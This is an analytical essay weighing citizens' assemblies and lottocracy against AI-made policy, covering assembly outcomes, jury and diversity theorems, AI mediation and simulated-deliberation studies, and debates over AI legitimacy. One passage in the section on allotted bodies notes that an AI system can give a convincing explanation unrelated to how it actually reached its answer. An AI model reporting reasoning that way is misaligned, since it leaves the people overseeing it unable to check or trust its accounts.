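Ireland has had the most famous success with citizens' assemblies. Its Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014 was one-third politicians and two-thirds citizens chosen to reflect the population. Same-sex marriage won the support of 79 percent of its members, and 62 percent of voters approved it in a 2015 referendum. An assembly of 99 citizens and no politicians then considered abortion. Allowing abortion without restriction as to reason was favored by 64 percent of its members, and in 2018, 66 percent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

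Irish voters have also rejected proposals that came from these assemblies. On the day voters approved same-sex marriage, 73 percent rejected a lower minimum age for presidential candidates, which the convention had narrowly supported. In 2024, 68 percent voted against an amendment on family and 74 percent against one on care, both of which grew out of a later assembly on gender equality. The government had softened the assembly's proposal on care, so this was not a clean test of the assembly's judgment. The earlier successes don't show that the assemblies caused the changes either, since polls had found majority support for same-sex marriage before the convention met.

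The political scientist Jane Suiter and her co-authors compared the assembly's discussions of abortion with those of a parliamentary committee and found that the citizens showed a deeper grasp of the subject. This is one of the few direct comparisons with elected politicians, but it measures how people reasoned aloud, not whether they reached a better decision.

Members of British Columbia's assembly voted 123 to 31 for a new voting system, the single transferable vote, and 146 to 7 to recommend it to the public, according to *BC-STV*, a page by FairVote, which campaigns for such systems. The referendum in May 2005 required 60 percent support, according to Ratner's *The BC Citizens' Assembly*. The proposal got 57.7 percent, and only 39 percent in a second referendum in 2009. A similar assembly in Ontario also backed a new system, but 63 percent of voters rejected it. The members had studied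 voting systems for months and most voters had not, so we can't tell from the disagreement which side was right.

The effect of a citizens' assembly can depend heavily on the government, as France's climate convention shows. In 2019 and 2020, 150 citizens considered how to cut emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially fair way. They made 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass these on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, and his government weakened or dropped many others before Parliament passed a climate law in 2021. The news site Reporterre counted about 10 percent of the proposals as adopted in full, while the government claimed a much higher figure by including partial measures. Members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

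Permanent assemblies are meant to make such follow-up more reliable. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a council of 24 citizens drawn by lot, who serve for 18 months, has chosen topics since 2019. A separate panel of fewer than 50 people then discusses each topic over three weekends, and the regional parliament has to respond. In Paris, a standing assembly of 100 residents drafted measures on homelessness that the city council adopted in 2024. The Polish city of Gdańsk went further and let panels of about 60 residents make binding decisions on matters such as flood protection. Governments also still try one-off assemblies. In October 2026, Connecticut's comptroller presented lawmakers with a 100-person assembly's ten recommendations on property tax and local funding, but it is too soon to know how lawmakers will respond.

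### The missing test of decision quality

Adoption rates and referendum results measure influence and popularity. To use assemblies as a baseline, we also need to know whether they make better decisions than the alternatives. There is very little evidence on this. A London School of Economics report reviewed 121 articles on climate and energy assemblies and found gaps in the research on how they affect justice, accountability and expertise. Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026), in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, write that evidence that assemblies reliably improve outcomes "does not currently exist".

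They accept that ordinary people can notice things experts miss. Someone who has felt looked down on in a clinic knows something about health care that its managers may not. Even a poor suggestion can lead to a good one. In their imagined example, citizens demand limousines to take patients to dialysis. Officials consider ordinary taxis as a compromise and find that they are cheaper than ambulances.

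But officials who feel pressure to take odd suggestions seriously will also feel pressure to accept bad ones. Hutton Ferris and Kniess give the example of a public consultation in Oregon in the late 1980s, which ranked vasectomies above hip replacements for public health coverage. That was an open consultation whose participants were not drawn by lot, so it is weak evidence against assemblies.

Their comparison with cheaper methods is more persuasive. A small panel that meets over several weekends can cost £30,000 to £100,000. A health service could instead interview patients, survey the public, or ask other experts or AI systems to look for flaws in its plans. For many questions about a particular illness, patients will know much more than a random sample of the public. An assembly is more useful when patients, taxpayers and other groups have competing interests that someone must weigh.

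### Condorcet's jury theorem

With so little evidence on outcomes, supporters often rely on two mathematical results. The Marquis de Condorcet published the older one in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct. If each member is more likely than not to be right, and members' errors are independent, then a majority vote is more reliable than any one member, and its reliability approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

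Let each of 101 voters be right with probability p. The chance that at least 51 are right is

P = Σ C(101, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from 101. If p is 0.55, the expected number of correct votes is 55.55, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5. The cutoff for a majority, 50.5 votes, is about one standard deviation below that average, so the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. With 25 voters, the figure is only 69 percent.

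If p is 0.45, the majority of 101 voters is right only about 16 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a single voter, and a larger group does even worse. We therefore can't use the theorem to show that assemblies are wise unless we already know that their members tend to be right.

Members also do not judge independently, because they hear the same speakers and talk to one another. Suppose the evidence misleads everyone in one case out of five, leaving each member a 40 percent chance of being right. In the other cases, suppose the chance is 58.75 percent, which keeps the average at 55. A majority vote of 101 members is then right about 77 percent of the time, and adding members cannot raise this above 80 percent. The choice of speakers, which organizers usually make, can therefore matter more than the size of the panel.

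Deliberation can still be worth the loss of independence if it makes members better informed. If it raised each member's chance of being right from 55 to 60 percent without adding shared errors, the majority would be right 98 percent of the time. That effect has to be tested for each topic, and most political topics have no agreed answer to check against.

### Hong and Page's diversity theorem

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published the second result in 2004, a proof that, under certain conditions, a group drawn at random from a large pool of problem solvers will outperform a group made up of the best individual solvers. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has used this result to argue for choosing lawmakers by lot.

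In their model, everyone agrees on how good each possible solution is. Each person starts from some solution and improves it until they can't improve it further. Nobody can always reach the best solution alone, but for every inferior solution, somebody in the pool can improve it. One way of thinking has the highest average score. Members of a group take turns until none can make further progress.

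Suppose a city has four possible flood plans, A, B, C and D, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Ana can turn A or B into C but can't improve C. Ben can turn A into B and C into D. Carla can turn B into D but can't improve A or C. Averaged over the four starting points, Ana reaches 3.25 points, and Ben and Carla reach 3 each. Two people who think like Ana still average only 3.25, because neither can improve C. Ben and Carla together always reach D. In a very large pool, the top scorers all think like Ana, but a big enough random group will include people like Ben and Carla.

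The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that this proves very little. The "best" group consists of copies of one person who, by assumption, gets stuck, while the random group is large enough to include someone who can make the next improvement. The conclusion is therefore almost one of the assumptions.

Defenders reply that a simple proof can still describe something real, because people who excel on the same test often have similar training. Hong and Page also ran simulations in which no two solvers were identical, and random groups of ten did slightly better than the ten best, with average scores of about 94.5 and 92.6 out of 100. That is a fair reply to the complaint about copies, but the result depends on the kind of problem. In those simulations, the value of one solution did not help predict the value of its neighbors. The philosopher Patrick Grim and his colleagues found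 in 2019 that when similar solutions had similar values, groups of the best solvers often did better. Similar solutions probably have similar values in many practical problems.

The assumption that people share the same values is an even bigger obstacle to applying the theorem in politics. Ana, Ben and Carla all want plan D once they see it, but residents who disagree about which neighborhood to protect first have no shared measure for ranking plans. The theorem gives a good reason to include varied people when a group with an agreed goal is trying to solve a hard problem. It doesn't show that a random group will choose the right goal or beat a team of experts picked to differ from one another.

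### When an assembly is hard to beat

AI can usually outperform an assembly easily on questions whose answers can be checked. A hundred residents can't sort 10,000 benefit claims by risk of overpayment, and there is no reason to expect them to predict refugees' job prospects better than a good model.

An assembly is much harder to beat on questions about aims and trade-offs, such as how many extra back injuries an inspectorate should accept to prevent one death. The best available standard for these may be what the public would choose if it had time to study the matter, and an assembly samples that choice directly, though imperfectly. Condorcet's arithmetic can also be used to estimate how often the two would agree. If 55 percent of the public would support a proposal after careful study, a majority of a truly random panel of 101 would support it about 84 percent of the time. At 65 percent,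 the panel would almost always support it.

Assemblies are least reliable on close questions. Where informed opinion is split 55 to 45, two independent panels would reach the same majority only about three-quarters of the time, even with no self-selection. An AI system that agreed with one panel that often would be doing as well as a second panel. Organizers could measure this rate of agreement by running two or more panels separately on the same question, as German local governments have sometimes done with parallel groups called planning cells. Until they do, a single disagreement between an AI system and an assembly is weak evidence against either.

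Many policies raise both kinds of question. A climate plan needs forecasts of how much each measure would cut emissions and a judgment about who should bear the cost. An AI system could forecast much better than the French convention and still have no good answer about who should bear the cost. For the whole plan, it may be fairest to compare the AI with an assembly that has the same forecasts, because an assembly without them would be too easy to beat.

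## AI compared directly with ordinary citizens

The best-known early comparison between an algorithm and ordinary people tested predictions about criminal defendants. US courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and its scores can influence bail, sentencing and parole. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) asked 400 people recruited online to make the same prediction. Each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants, giving their sex, age, current charge and earlier offenses, and guessed whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. A simple formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which has 137.

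However, the task suited amateurs, because the descriptions listed only the strongest predictors and participants learned after every guess whether it was right. Judges rarely have either advantage, as Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) point out in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. When they repeated the experiment with 645 people, they got almost the same result on the original cases. They then asked about rearrest for violent crime, which occurred in 11 percent of cases. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, people with feedback 83 percent, and people without it 60 percent, because they greatly overestimated the risk. But predicting that nobody would be rearrested would also have been right 89 percent of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure here.

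Ranking people by risk is a better test. In one set of cases, 9 percent of people had returned to prison, and participants saw ten extra facts about each person. The half they rated riskiest contained 58 percent of those who returned, compared with 50 percent for a random half. The figure was 74 percent for the half rated riskiest by an existing risk tool and 80 percent for the researchers' own model. These are lifts of about 1.2, 1.5 and 1.6 over random selection, so untrained people did only slightly better than chance. Because the participants judged alone, this is weak evidence about juries or assemblies.

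### How the AI mediator works

Answers to questions of value can't be checked against a record of outcomes, such as arrests. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) instead tested whether an AI system could write a statement that a divided group would endorse. The system, built at Google DeepMind, is called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups, usually of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never talk to one another directly.

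1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts possible group statements, 16 at a time according to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026).
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on that member's opinion. The system counts these predictions as votes and keeps the winner. It repeats the process until it has four statements.
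4. The members rank the four statements themselves, then privately criticize the winner.
5. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way. The members rank these and choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Both elections use the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs and prevents near-duplicates from splitting the vote. Suppose five of a group's nine members prefer either of two almost identical drafts to a third, but three rank one first and two rank the other first. The third draft would win a count of first choices with the other four votes, but the Schulze method would pick one of the two similar drafts. The follow-up essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to make the statements popular.

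### Results against human mediators

The experiments included 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one randomly chosen member acted as a human mediator. These mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the AI's. The groups preferred the AI's statements 56 percent of the time, a modest margin over amateurs who had no critique round. The AI's statements averaged 126 words, against 105 for the human mediators' statements. Length improved ratings, but members still agreed more with the AI's statements after the researchers adjusted for it. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

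The critique round helped. Members chose the revised statement over the original 64 to 68 percent of the time, and in a further experiment, revisions based on the critiques ranked higher than ones that ignored them. People in the minority made up 29 percent of a divided group on average. Their views had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones, according to an analysis of the text.

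Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points after AI mediation but did not change when people only read and rated one another's opinions. However, in an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The benefit may therefore come from mediation itself, in which case the AI's main advantages are speed and cost.

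The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people recruited to represent the UK population. Over three one-hour sessions in 2023, small groups discussed the same nine questions. Views moved in a consistent direction on five of them. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60 to 75 percent. Views on Brexit did not move. The assembly heard no experts, and the researchers did not run a matching assembly with human facilitators. The results show that AI mediation can work with a representative group, but not that it works better than an ordinary assembly.

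### Criticisms and successors

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, objects that a popular statement may only be worded to suit everyone, so its popularity does not show that members reasoned their way to common ground. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes two related objections from 2025. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the system's goal, training data and voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and his co-authors reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement. The shift in members' views is some evidence that they engaged with one another's positions, but Flechtner is right that a ranking can't show how they reasoned.

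Tests of other systems have given less encouraging results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), live groups allocated money to charities with or without an AI facilitator. Average satisfaction was the same either way, and members felt about equally well heard. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured how the opinions of 4,088 Americans changed after they discussed policy with an AI system, and compared the changes with those in earlier deliberative polls. Polarization between the parties had fallen during those polls, but the AI conversations had no clear effect on it. One likely reason is that a chatbot user doesn't meet anyone from the other party.

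A successor called Habermolt lets AI agents take part on people's behalf. An agent interviews its user, then writes opinions and ranks statements while the user is away. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) found that these opinions were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the specific topic, although there were only 33 from such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same phrase. Longer user profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. The opinions may therefore reflect the model more than the users.

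In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) gave AI a smaller role. Their tool presented the likely views of absent groups to a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Participants said it raised points they had not considered, though some were too general. This use seems more sensible because real members can ignore a bad suggestion.

### Simulating an assembly

A cheaper idea is to replace the members with simulated citizens. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had a language model vote as a range of citizens with profiles based on census data, then used the results as target preferences for training an AI. The paper calls this a simulated citizens' assembly, but it is closer to a simulated poll because the simulated citizens vote without deliberating.

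*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested a fuller simulation against South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers used survey records to create 498 simulated participants for each of six language models. The simulated participants read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six.

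| Stage | Real panel in favor of resuming | Six simulations in favor of resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 28.7–89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34.0–63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6–49.1% |

*Percentages leave out people who chose neither side.*

All six simulations ended with a majority for stopping construction, the opposite of the real result. The models gave the real result correctly when asked directly, but it did not carry over to the participants they simulated. Discussion also had little effect on the outcome. When each simulated participant saw only its own earlier arguments, the final shares were within 9 points of those after debate.

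The simulation was given only five facts about each person, and its debates were much less substantial than the panel's three-day session. A more detailed simulation might do better, but most of the models had people's opinions wrong before the debates began. In a separate test on Korean survey questions, two simulated people of the same sex, age, education and region gave the same pair of answers 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for real people.

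*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) reports a similar test using the briefings from America in One Room. On a scale of 0 to 10, real participants' hostility toward the other party fell by 0.21 points. It rose by 0.50 in GPT-5.1's simulation, fell by more than a point in three others, and barely changed in the fifth. The real participants also spent a weekend talking to one another, while the models only read, so the comparison is not entirely fair. But simulated hostility also fell by 0.75 points when GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 instead read articles about topics such as pasta and chess, so much of the apparent change of mind has nothing to do with the arguments.

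Flechtner compared groups of five AI agents with real citizens' assemblies on 12 topics, using a measure called the Deliberative Reason Index. Before and after discussion, members rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. For each pair of members, the index takes the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings. The score is

1 − 2 × the average gap between the two correlations

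If two people's ratings correlate at 0.6 and their rankings at 0.4, the gap is 0.2 and the score is 0.6. A high score means that people who see the issue alike also favor similar policies. It doesn't mean that they agree or are right.

Human assemblies raised their scores by about 0.099 on average, compared with about 0.029 for AI groups given detailed instructions on how to deliberate. The AI groups' discussions were almost as respectful and well argued as the human ones, so a reader of the transcripts could easily miss the difference in score gains. The AI groups began with about a third of the diversity of views found in the human assemblies. In a small pilot, giving the agents personas based on real assembly members raised their diversity of views above the human level but did not improve their scores.

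### Why 300 copies are not 300 jurors

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that jurors make independent errors, and copies of one model do not. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two votes. If votes are independent, the variance of their average is the variance of one vote divided by N. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, so the formula divides N by the same amount. If the copies always answer alike, ρ is 1 and they count as one vote. If ρ is 0.2, 300 copies count as about 4.9 independent votes, and a million would count as only about 5.

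A vote among many copies of a model cancels out random variation in its answers but not the mistakes it makes consistently. If the model's most common answer is correct on 80 percent of questions, the vote will be right about 80 percent of the time, however many more copies the agency adds.

Combining votes from different models helps less than one might hope. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) states a similar result in its title. By the formula above, nine votes are worth two independent votes when ρ is about 0.44.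 *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) adds that shared errors can change how many votes a committee should require to approve something.

Citizens in an assembly aren't fully independent either, but real people with similar backgrounds differ far more than simulated people do. An agency that wants varied criticism of a plan therefore shouldn't expect to get it by running one model 300 times.

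### Accepting a decision one opposes

Political scientists call people's willingness to accept a decision that went against them "losers' consent." Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could increase it. They randomly assigned 181 Americans to four groups. Some took a 45-minute voice interview with an AI system about their lives and views, some used an interactive display of other people's experiences, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone voted on three proposals, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and then learned that the decision had gone against them.

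The display showed each interviewed person's predicted support for the proposal, along with recordings of them describing relevant experiences. Among people who had not taken the interview, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, but this result is less certain (90 percent interval 0.04 to 0.64). The display did not change people's views on the policies. The interview made people feel more heard, but among those who took it, the display raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing.

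The result is promising, but it should worry anyone who treats trust as proof of a fair process. The researchers chose which profiles to display so that average support would match the outcome they had already set. An agency could use the same method to make an unfair decision feel fair. The experiment also didn't compare AI with an assembly, official or lottery, so it can't show whether people accept losing more readily when AI is involved.

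### What a fair head-to-head test needs

A fair test gives the AI and the citizens the same question and evidence, hides from the judges who produced each answer, follows the results over time, and sets the criterion for success beforehand. Existing studies meet only some of these conditions.

| Study | Same question and evidence | Blind rating | Later outcomes | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
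| Lin and colleagues | Yes, for their own model | Not needed | Yes | Rearrest or return to prison |
| Tessler and colleagues | Yes, against human mediators | Unclear | No | Group members' preference |
| Jang and colleagues | Same question, less evidence | Not needed | No | Match with the real panel |
| Wali and Tayyab | Same briefings, no discussion | Not needed | No | Match with real opinion change |
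| Fulay and colleagues | No human alternative | Not applicable | No | Trust and acceptance |

None of these studies asked an AI system and an assembly to recommend a policy and then had anyone judge which recommendation was better. A city could do this when deciding how to spend its flood protection budget. It would draw two panels by lot from the same pool of volunteers, to see how much human groups differ from each other. Both panels and the AI system would get the same briefings and expert testimony. An editor would put the three recommendations into the same format and length, because length alone can affect ratings. Another group of residents, also drawn by lot and given the same evidence, would then rate the recommendations without knowing where they came from.

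The city should publish its criterion before anyone starts. Raters' preferences are a reasonable standard for the trade-offs, while experts can check the facts and cost estimates. The question should also be new, since a model's training data may include an earlier assembly's decision.

Comparing the AI with a panel on one question would provide little evidence about which generally gives better recommendations. If the AI's recommendation beat the panel's on 60 percent of questions, a study would need about 200 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Holding a separate panel for each question would cost £6 million, even with cheap panels at £30,000 each. If the AI won 75 percent of the time, about 30 questions would be enough. A first study should therefore look for large differences and use short, cheap panels.

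Comparing outcomes is harder, because a city can carry out only one plan and can't observe what would have happened under the other. A group of towns could solve this by drawing lots to decide which adopt the AI's recommendation and which adopt their panel's. Few councils would agree to that for flood defenses, but some might for bus timetables or library hours, where they could reverse a bad choice within a year.

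## Legitimacy: whether the case for lottocracy also supports rule by AI

An AI system could give better advice than every panel of citizens tested against it and still have no right to make law. Philosophers call that right legitimacy, and they disagree about how far good results can establish it. Supporters of lottocracy face the same question because they often defend it by its results, which an AI might achieve without any citizens taking part.

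### Guerrero's proposal

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero set out the best-known plan for a lottocracy in *Against Elections* (2014). He would replace the elected legislature with single-issue legislatures for fields such as agriculture or tax. Each would have about 300 members, chosen by lot for three-year terms. A hundred would leave every year, so two-thirds of the members would always have at least a year's experience.

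Guerrero earlier spoke of 30 such legislatures, in Rutgers Today's *Replacing elections with random selection could free the legislature*. His 2024 book has 20, with 450 members each, according to Greene's (2026) review, *Lottocracy*. Another review, in Boston Review, describes how they would work. Advocacy and citizens' groups would propose topics, and members in their second or third year would choose among them. The members would then hear from experts, campaigners and people affected, discuss what they heard, and vote. Nobody would have to serve, but members would earn at least $100,000 a year, or 1.1 times their usual income if they normally earn more than that.

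Guerrero thinks elections don't make policy follow what the public wants or produce good government. Voters lack the time to study complicated issues, so they can't tell whether their representatives are doing a good job, and powerful interests can capture those representatives. Elections also deepen political divisions and make politicians focus on the next few years. He expects citizens chosen by lot, with three years to study one subject and no campaign to run, to make better laws that are closer to what an informed public would want.

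This is mostly a prediction, since no modern country has tried lottocracy. The citizens' assemblies that governments have held are weak evidence because most only gave advice. The Boston Review article also questions whether three years is long enough. It cites a figure that 54 percent of Americans read at a sixth-grade level, and points out that members would have to leave just as they were becoming competent.

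### The Landru argument

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, assumes that Guerrero's predictions are right and asks what would follow. He imagines an AI system called Landru, after a computer that rules a society in *Star Trek*. Landru learns what people want from surveys and social media, and it drafts laws. Politicians start to copy its drafts, which are better than their own. One day a politician ignores its advice, with bad results, and the angry public votes to adopt all its proposals automatically. The argument for doing so is short:

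1. We should make laws by whichever method is most responsive to the public and governs best.
2. Landru would be more responsive and govern better than politicians or allotted legislatures.
3. Therefore, Landru should make the laws.

To support the claim about Landru's abilities, Slater writes that it could give everyone's opinion equal weight, notice changes in opinion between elections, and change the law at once. Members of a legislature chosen by lot would need much time to learn about their subject, and Landru would be cheaper once built. He simply stipulates that it would respect people's rights.

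Responsiveness is harder to achieve than this suggests. Guerrero complains that voters know too little about policy, so a system that followed daily surveys would respond to the same opinions he distrusts. Landru would have to work out what people would want after studying an issue, and the models that simulated South Korea's panel on nuclear reactors did this badly. But better models may overcome this problem, and Slater is mainly interested in whether we should accept the argument if Landru worked perfectly.

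Guerrero would not accept the Landru argument, because he does not think responsiveness and good government are all that matters, as Slater acknowledges in a footnote. In *Alexander Guerrero’s new book* (2024), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, Guerrero writes that his book also defends lottocracy on grounds of equality, participation, accountability and legitimacy. The argument is therefore a problem only for people who defend lottocracy purely by its results.

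Defenders of lottocracy already faced a similar problem with experts. The Boston Review article raises the question of why, if we can identify experts good enough to teach an allotted legislature, we shouldn't let them make the decisions. Nobody would have randomly chosen citizens design a bridge after listening to engineers' presentations. Guerrero replies that rule by experts violates political equality. That is a reasonable answer, but it concerns who holds power rather than how well they use it. He needs the same kind of answer to Landru.

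### Authorization

Slater's answer is that the public must authorize important decisions, meaning it must give them its informed approval. He compares the public to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking. The assistant has wronged the employer even if the employer would have ordered the same furniture. If the employer had told the assistant to handle such things, the assistant would have done nothing wrong, but the employer still would not have made the decision.

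Slater argues that this matters because we value autonomy. He relies on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who thinks autonomous people decide for themselves what is valuable and live by it, through choices that make them responsible for how their lives go. Slater applies this idea to a whole society. If Landru makes all the laws, the laws may suit the public perfectly, but the public is no longer responsible for them.

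Slater draws two conditions from this. The public must authorize decisions regularly, because autonomy describes how a person or a society lives over a long period, not at one moment. People must also understand roughly what they are approving and why, because they can't be responsible for policies they know nothing about. An AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow would fail this second condition, so Slater calls for explainable AI. He accepts that not everyone needs to follow the explanation, as long as some citizens can and pass it on to others.

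Slater's weakest step is to assume that autonomy works in much the same way for a society as for a person. The employer has one will, but a law may pass with 52 percent of the vote, and it is hard to see how the other 48 percent are its authors. It seems right to say that they had an equal vote and a fair chance to persuade the others, but then the argument depends on equality as well as authorship.

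### Would a vote every fifty years be enough?

Slater raises the possibility that a society could vote once every fifty years on whether to keep Landru. His condition about regularity seems to rule this out, though he doesn't say exactly how often the society should vote. Someone who turned 18 just after one vote would be 68 at the next. If adult life lasts 60 years and adults are spread evenly across all ages, then just before each vote, five-sixths of adults would never have had a say on Landru. The average over the fifty years would be about 42 percent.

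A vote every five years, about as often as a normal parliamentary election, would reduce the average to about 4 percent. But unlike an election, a yes-or-no vote on Landru offers no choice between rival programs and no losing side ready to take over next time. After a few decades, hardly anyone may be left with experience of drafting laws, so voting no could seem reckless even to people who dislike the system.

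Voters could instead choose every five years between several AI systems with different published priorities. That would probably meet Slater's condition about regularity nearly as well as elections do. It is much less clear whether voters could understand what they were choosing, but many voters don't read party manifestos either.

### Does the objection apply to allotted bodies too?

Slater thinks the case for lottocracy also supports rule by AI. In a pure lottocracy, the few hundred members of each legislature make the laws, and everyone else's only role is to obey them. He suggests the same remedy for lottocracy as for AI. The members would explain their proposal to the public, and the public would vote on whether to adopt it.

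Holding a vote on every law would be impractical. If 20 legislatures each passed five laws a year, voters would face 100 questions. Reading about each for an hour would take two and a half working weeks, so voters would again be deciding on issues they have no time to study, which is what Guerrero wanted to avoid. A more realistic system would hold votes only on the most important laws and renew a general mandate for the rest every few years. Slater allows for something like this, since he thinks approving a general direction may sometimes be enough.

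The same arrangement could authorize an AI system. The main remaining difference would be how reliably each explains its decisions. Members of an allotted body can describe the arguments that persuaded them, and other people can compare these accounts with what the members said during the debate. An AI system can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. People do this too, so the difference is one of degree, and better methods for checking an AI's reasoning could reduce it. Slater's objection is therefore a reason to keep voting, but not much of a reason to prefer citizens chosen by lot over an AI.

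### Lafont and blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a related objection to giving power to bodies chosen by lot. She calls them a "shortcut" because a small group settles a question without first persuading everyone else, who must then defer to it blindly. *Lottocracy Versus Democracy* (Rummens and Geenens, 2023) develops this objection, and *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* (Landa and Pevnick, 2020) also criticizes the expectation that the public should simply defer. Supporters of lottocracy argue that the members are "like us", so we can accept their decisions as our own.

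Suppose that 60 percent of a panel opposes a new tax before the hearings and 40 percent opposes it afterward. A woman who was not on the panel still opposes the tax. If nobody moved the other way, a third of the members who started out on her side changed their minds. The panel's vote gives her some reason to think again, but it doesn't show that she would have changed her mind too.

Rummens and Geenens argue that elections avoid this problem because parties debate in public, citizens follow the debate and respond, and the parties adjust, so the whole society takes part in forming an opinion. They admit to comparing an ideal electoral system with an ideal lottocracy, because there is no full lottocracy to study. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out much of Guerrero's case, which is about how badly elections work in practice.

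Real voters also defer a good deal. Few people have a view on most of the bills their parliament passes, and someone who chose a party for its tax policy knows almost nothing about what it will do on water quality, though they usually know the party's general direction. The Boston Review article quotes Lafont and Nadia Urbinati's argument that voters, by choosing some parties and programs over others, limit what representatives can do until the next election. Guerrero's plan has nothing comparable. Greene adds that the plan gives mass movements no obvious way to take power and change course, and that a protest vote lets people both express anger and affect policy.

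A referendum after an assembly is the most convincing reply to Lafont. Voters can treat the assembly's recommendation as advice from people who have studied the question, and they can reject it, as Irish voters have several times. Rummens and Geenens mention two other compromises. Several writers, including Arash Abizadeh, would pair a chamber chosen by lot with an elected one, and Mark Warren suggests that citizens should defer to bodies chosen this way only on unimportant issues. All three replies seem sound, but they defend a mixed system, not Guerrero's plan to do without elections.

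Lafont's objection is stronger against AI. A panel shows directly what some ordinary people thought after hearing the evidence, whereas an AI system can only predict what they would think. This difference would matter less if the system's predictions had matched the conclusions of dozens of real panels on new questions. Even then, the public would be deferring to a forecast of its opinion when it could have formed that opinion itself.

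Guerrero insists that people outside the legislatures could still protest, petition and organize. The Boston Review article replies that, on his own theory, members should mostly ignore them. If the public's views on policy are ignorant or shaped by powerful interests, members should listen to what people say about their own lives but not to what they say about the law. This is probably too strict, because a member can learn from a good argument whoever makes it. But the more a legislature is insulated from uninformed opinion, the less influence everyone else has, and Landru would have the same problem.

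### Rule by fellow citizens

Unlike Landru, the members of an allotted body are citizens who will have to live under the laws they make. After three years, the members who set tax rates go back to being ordinary taxpayers at those rates. Greene describes a thought experiment from Guerrero's book in which a plane crashes and the few unhurt passengers suddenly have to make decisions for all the survivors. Nobody elected them, but it seems right for them to act, surely in part because they are stranded too.

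Being a fellow citizen is not enough to make a ruler legitimate, because most dictators are citizens of the countries they rule. Supporters of lottocracy add that a lottery gives everybody an equal chance to serve. Scott, in *Ensuring Fair Value*, bases this argument on the philosopher John Rawls's view that people with similar talents and motivation should have roughly the same chance of holding political office, whatever their class. Scott argues that a lottery can achieve this and elections can't, because money, connections and fame will always help candidates.

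Under Landru, everyone also has the same chance of ruling, which is zero, just as the housing office treats three families equally if it leaves the flat empty. So the argument needs the further claim that a share in power is worth having. Rawls's principle supplies this claim, because it concerns how much a political liberty is really worth to the person who has it, and the right to hold an office that no longer exists is worth nothing.

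### How large is the equal chance?

The chance of serving in Guerrero's legislatures would be small. With 20 legislatures of 300 members, and a third of each replaced every year, there would be 2,000 new seats a year. Over 60 years of adult life that makes 120,000 seats. If there are 200 million adults at any time, each person's chance of serving is

120,000/200,000,000 = 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,700

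The larger legislatures in the 2024 book would need 3,000 new members a year, which raises a person's lifetime chance of serving to about 1 in 1,100. Greene reports that Guerrero puts the lifetime chance of serving in a lottocratic institution much higher, at roughly 12 percent. That would take about 400,000 places a year in a country of this size, so Guerrero's figure must include many other bodies, probably including state and local ones.

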